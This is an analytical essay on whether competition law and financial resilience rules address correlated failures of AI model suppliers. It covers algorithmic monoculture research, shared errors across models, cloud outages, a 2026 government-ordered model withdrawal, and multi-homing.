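In its March 2026 paper, the Board acknowledges that members of Parliament worry about the country's exposure to "single points of failure or attack". It says the CMA's job does not include deciding "the appropriate level of resilience for the market", which involves trade-offs for government to make. The CMA can mention resilience as one benefit of more competition and advise the government on it, but it does not treat a lack of resilience as a problem to fix for its own sake.

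When British authorities review a merger, they assess whether it will substantially lessen competition, and in a market investigation they look for an adverse effect on competition. The American Clayton Act sets a similar test for mergers. Under the Sherman Act, a monopoly is unlawful only if the company gained or kept it by improper means, so a supplier does not break the law merely by being so large that its failure would be a disaster.

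Competition authorities can still consider fragility as a matter of quality, because customers pay for reliability. If two suppliers compete to have fewer outages, an authority can object that a merger would end that rivalry. But that objection addresses only how often a supplier fails, not how many users fail together, which is what the monoculture argument is about.

In a hypothetical merger, two cloud companies that each serve 20% of customers and each fail in 1% of months move everyone onto one system without changing prices or reliability. Each customer still loses service in 1% of months, so nobody's product has become worse. But an outage now hits 40% of customers at once, and the harm falls largely on people outside the contract, such as hospital patients. A test based on what customers get for their money can hardly detect this harm.

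An authority would probably oppose that merger anyway, because it would raise the HHI by 0.08 and remove a large rival. Fragility would then be a secondary argument in an ordinary merger case. Competition law is much less useful when competition is healthy but failures are still correlated. If five developers compete fiercely on price but train on the same data, an authority may have no merger to block or monopoly to challenge.

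American courts have also been unwilling to weigh competition against safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful in that profession. An AI developer that agreed with rivals not to compete would therefore struggle to defend the agreement by arguing that racing is unsafe. By the same logic, an agency would probably struggle to block a merger that left competition intact but made society more fragile.

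British law lets ministers get around this by intervening in a merger on a short list of public-interest grounds, which they can extend with Parliament's approval. In 2008, during the financial crisis, they added the stability of the financial system. The government then used the new ground to let Lloyds TSB take over HBOS, a rival bank close to collapse, although the competition authority at the time had warned that the deal could substantially lessen competition. If ministers added the resilience of AI services to the list, they could use it to stop a merger, or to approve one on the argument that a failing developer's customers would be safer with a stronger company.

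## Would more competing suppliers make failures less widespread?

New suppliers protect users well only if the failure correlation *r* is low, which depends on the type of failure. An outage or a loss of access usually affects one supplier, so customers of the others can carry on. The same wrong answer or security weakness can appear in every supplier's model if developers use similar data and methods. But suppliers that share a cloud, a network or a type of chip can also go down together, even if their models are different.

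### Sharing an algorithm can hurt even when nothing breaks

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do damage without any attack or outage. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, and the firms then take turns in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked person still available on its list. A firm can use its own recruiters, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but produces the same list for both firms if they both use it.

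Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate two rival firms' recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm would leave both firms worse off if they both used it instead of their recruiters. Each firm would still do best to use it, whatever the other did. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must on average be better than the second person on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first chooses less accurately.

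A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is excellent and the other two are useless. Recruiters rank the excellent one first 60% of the time and last otherwise, while the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time and last otherwise. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 56% |
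| Firm uses recruiters | 36% | 42% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it and each hires her 40% of the time. With recruiters, each would have hired her 42% of the time. Two independent teams of recruiters get two chances to spot her, whereas a second firm with the same algorithm just goes further down a list that may already be wrong. (It would be best if one firm used each method, since one of them would then hire her 92% of the time. But the firm with recruiters would gain by switching.)

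Sharing one algorithm makes the average result worse here, whereas concentration left the average loss unchanged in the earlier worked example. This happens only under fairly narrow conditions. If the algorithm were right more than 84% of the time, sharing it would give better results than using two teams of recruiters. The firms also have to compete for the same people, so two hospitals that use one model to read their own patients' scans don't incur this loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but it doesn't settle whether that holds in other models of monoculture.

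A second vendor would help if its algorithm made different mistakes. Two independent algorithms, each right 80% of the time, would get the excellent candidate hired 96% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 80%.

### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves for comparison.

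Two good models often agree simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the wrong answers matched. They then estimated how much more often models agree if they share certain features:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
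| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row shows that, on Helm, two accurate models from different companies agree on errors more than two average models from the same company. This is worrying for competition policy because, if the pattern continues, competition to build the best model could make the leading models more alike even as the number of developers grows. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

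They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people and 75% would get nothing. So using different models removed most of the overlap, though far from all of it. (Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job.)

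In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. But they did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models did. Accuracy can therefore matter more than diversity.

None of these agreement rates measures the failure correlation *r* from the worked example. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently. Both will be wrong on 1% of questions and *r* is 0, but they could still choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. Two models that always fail on the same questions have an *r* of 1 even if their wrong answers never match. Calculating *r* requires knowing how often each model fails and how often both fail together. Even then, the result would describe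 failures on individual questions, whereas the *r* in the worked example describes suppliers failing in the same month.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) objects more broadly that any claim of excess agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one includes. Random guessing is a weak standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to one tempting option and the rest split evenly between two others, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the Helm average.

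The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. This raises the correlations, so they are not a direct estimate of *r*. If half the questions resolved yes, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities uniformly at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

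*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts for each pair, so the problem remains even under a stricter standard. Because a count of providers may overstate diversity, the paper recommends that auditors measure how models behave relative to one another and check the results against actual failures.

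The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that rival models fail independently, but it does not give a value for *r* in the formula. It also does not show why models share mistakes, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a question is simply hard, another entrant will probably get it wrong too, but an entrant with different data could help if existing models were all trained on the same flawed data.

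### Outages and shared infrastructure

When one developer's servers fail, its rivals' servers usually keep running, so more suppliers should mean smaller outages. The exception is when rivals depend on the same company further up the supply chain.

On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many users, along with X and many other websites, because they all relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. Cloudflare traced the fault to a database change that doubled the size of a file its software used to recognise bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit and the software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and train separate models, but a customer who paid for both could have lost both that day.

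A month earlier, on 20 October, a fault at AWS took down Perplexity, an AI search service that lets paying users choose between several developers' models. Switching models did not help those users, because the service itself ran on AWS.

Shared chips probably create a weaker link between rivals' failures. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, developers would struggle to expand, but the chips already in their data centres would keep working. A security flaw in a common chip, or in the software that runs it, could affect several developers much faster.

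### The June 2026 withdrawal

Vipra and Korinek worried that a supplier might cut off customers it wanted to compete with. Government action can also cut customers off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading supplier, to stop foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, while its other models stayed available.

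As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak, and that it suspected no provider could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but if it is right, switching to a rival would restore access without removing the vulnerability to jailbreaks.

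Some customers asked the administration to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter from more than a hundred executives at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. Others could fall back on Anthropic's older models, but a writer at ServeTheHome, a technology site, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because those models were much less accurate at it.

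Governments and companies outside the United States had more reason to look elsewhere. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reported that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Gordon also quoted an analyst who expected companies and governments to explore models from other countries and Chinese models that anyone can download.

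But the same government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. A new American developer would add a supplier without removing government restrictions as a shared cause of failure.

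Downloadable models protect better against a withdrawal, but the most capable ones came from China. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the US government might stop American firms from using them. A company seeking protection from political decisions would therefore have to consider which government could interfere with each supplier.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Zhao reported in *AI商业模式遭冲击*, an August article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the withdrawal had clearly slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June. By August, though, analysts and investors thought customers cared more about price and performance than about political risk. This is roughly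 consistent with buyers underinvesting in protection against rare failures, but it could also mean that losing two models for less than three weeks did most of them little harm.

### Keeping a second supplier

Customers can reduce their dependence on any one supplier by multi-homing, without waiting for the market to change. In the worked example, a total failure is a hundred times rarer with two independent suppliers than with one. But if the main supplier's failures and the backup's have a correlation of 0.5, the backup only halves the risk, and even that assumes the customer can switch to it at once.

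Most companies cannot switch models quickly. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a working product in the past year, 70% said the switch took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. In 45% of cases, either performance fell and the company had to rework the product, or the company went back to the old model.

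Software that directs requests to different models can make switching a one-line change. But engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit one model, and a new model may behave differently. PayPal reduced its fine-tuning (training a model further on the company's own examples) partly because it had to repeat the work for every new model. These replacements were mostly planned. In an emergency, a customer might accept worse answers for a day, but a customer who hasn't tested the backup won't know how much worse they are.

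As with clouds, an organisation can use many models without having a backup for any of them. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) cites a report by F5, a company that sells software for managing network and AI traffic, which found that organisations use seven models on average and that 52% chain or coordinate several. If a product needs all seven to work, and each independently fails in 1% of months, the product fails in nearly 7% of them. If any of the seven could replace the others, the product would fail only when all seven failed at once, which would almost never happen.

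Customers' backup plans can also interfere with one another. If two suppliers split the market equally and one fails, moving all its customers to the other doubles that supplier's load and may make it fail too. With five equal suppliers, each remaining supplier's load rises by only 25%. The variance formula omits this advantage of having more suppliers.

### Rules for suppliers that everyone depends on

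Since much of the benefit of a backup goes to other people, some customers will buy too little protection. Regulators have done the most about this in finance. The 53% figure in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

Under the British law on *Critical third parties*, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier need not have raised prices or harmed a rival, so the law addresses the harm that the competition tests discussed earlier tend to miss. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle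 in July 2026 and five more companies on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. One of the nine, the payments company Form3, runs its services on several clouds at once, which gives it protection that many customers lack.

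The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems and report incidents. Outside suppliers cause a third of technology failures, according to a DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). DORA also lets European regulators designate critical suppliers, inspect them, demand information from them and make recommendations, with penalties in some circumstances. Risk managers question how much control these powers give regulators over American cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

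In November 2025 the European authorities designated 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were still not on the list in early December 2026. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. So neither regime had designated a specialist AI developer by then, although both covered the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models.

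One of DORA's criteria is whether customers have suitable alternatives. That makes sense for outages, but it could mislead regulators about shared errors, because five interchangeable models may look like plenty of alternatives but have the same flaw. Neither regime could have prevented the June withdrawal, because a European regulator can check whether a bank has a plan for losing its supplier but can't overrule an American export order.

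The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves, in every industry. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that signal systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, and it considers business reach as one factor. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

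In one respect, this measure suits the monoculture argument better than market share does, because several competing models can all meet the threshold. Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. But they don't have to guarantee continued access, and their customers don't have to keep a backup. The threshold also doesn't account for how much each customer depends on the model, so a model used by fifty hospitals with no alternative would fall below it, even though one used by ten thousand shops that could switch within an hour would qualify.
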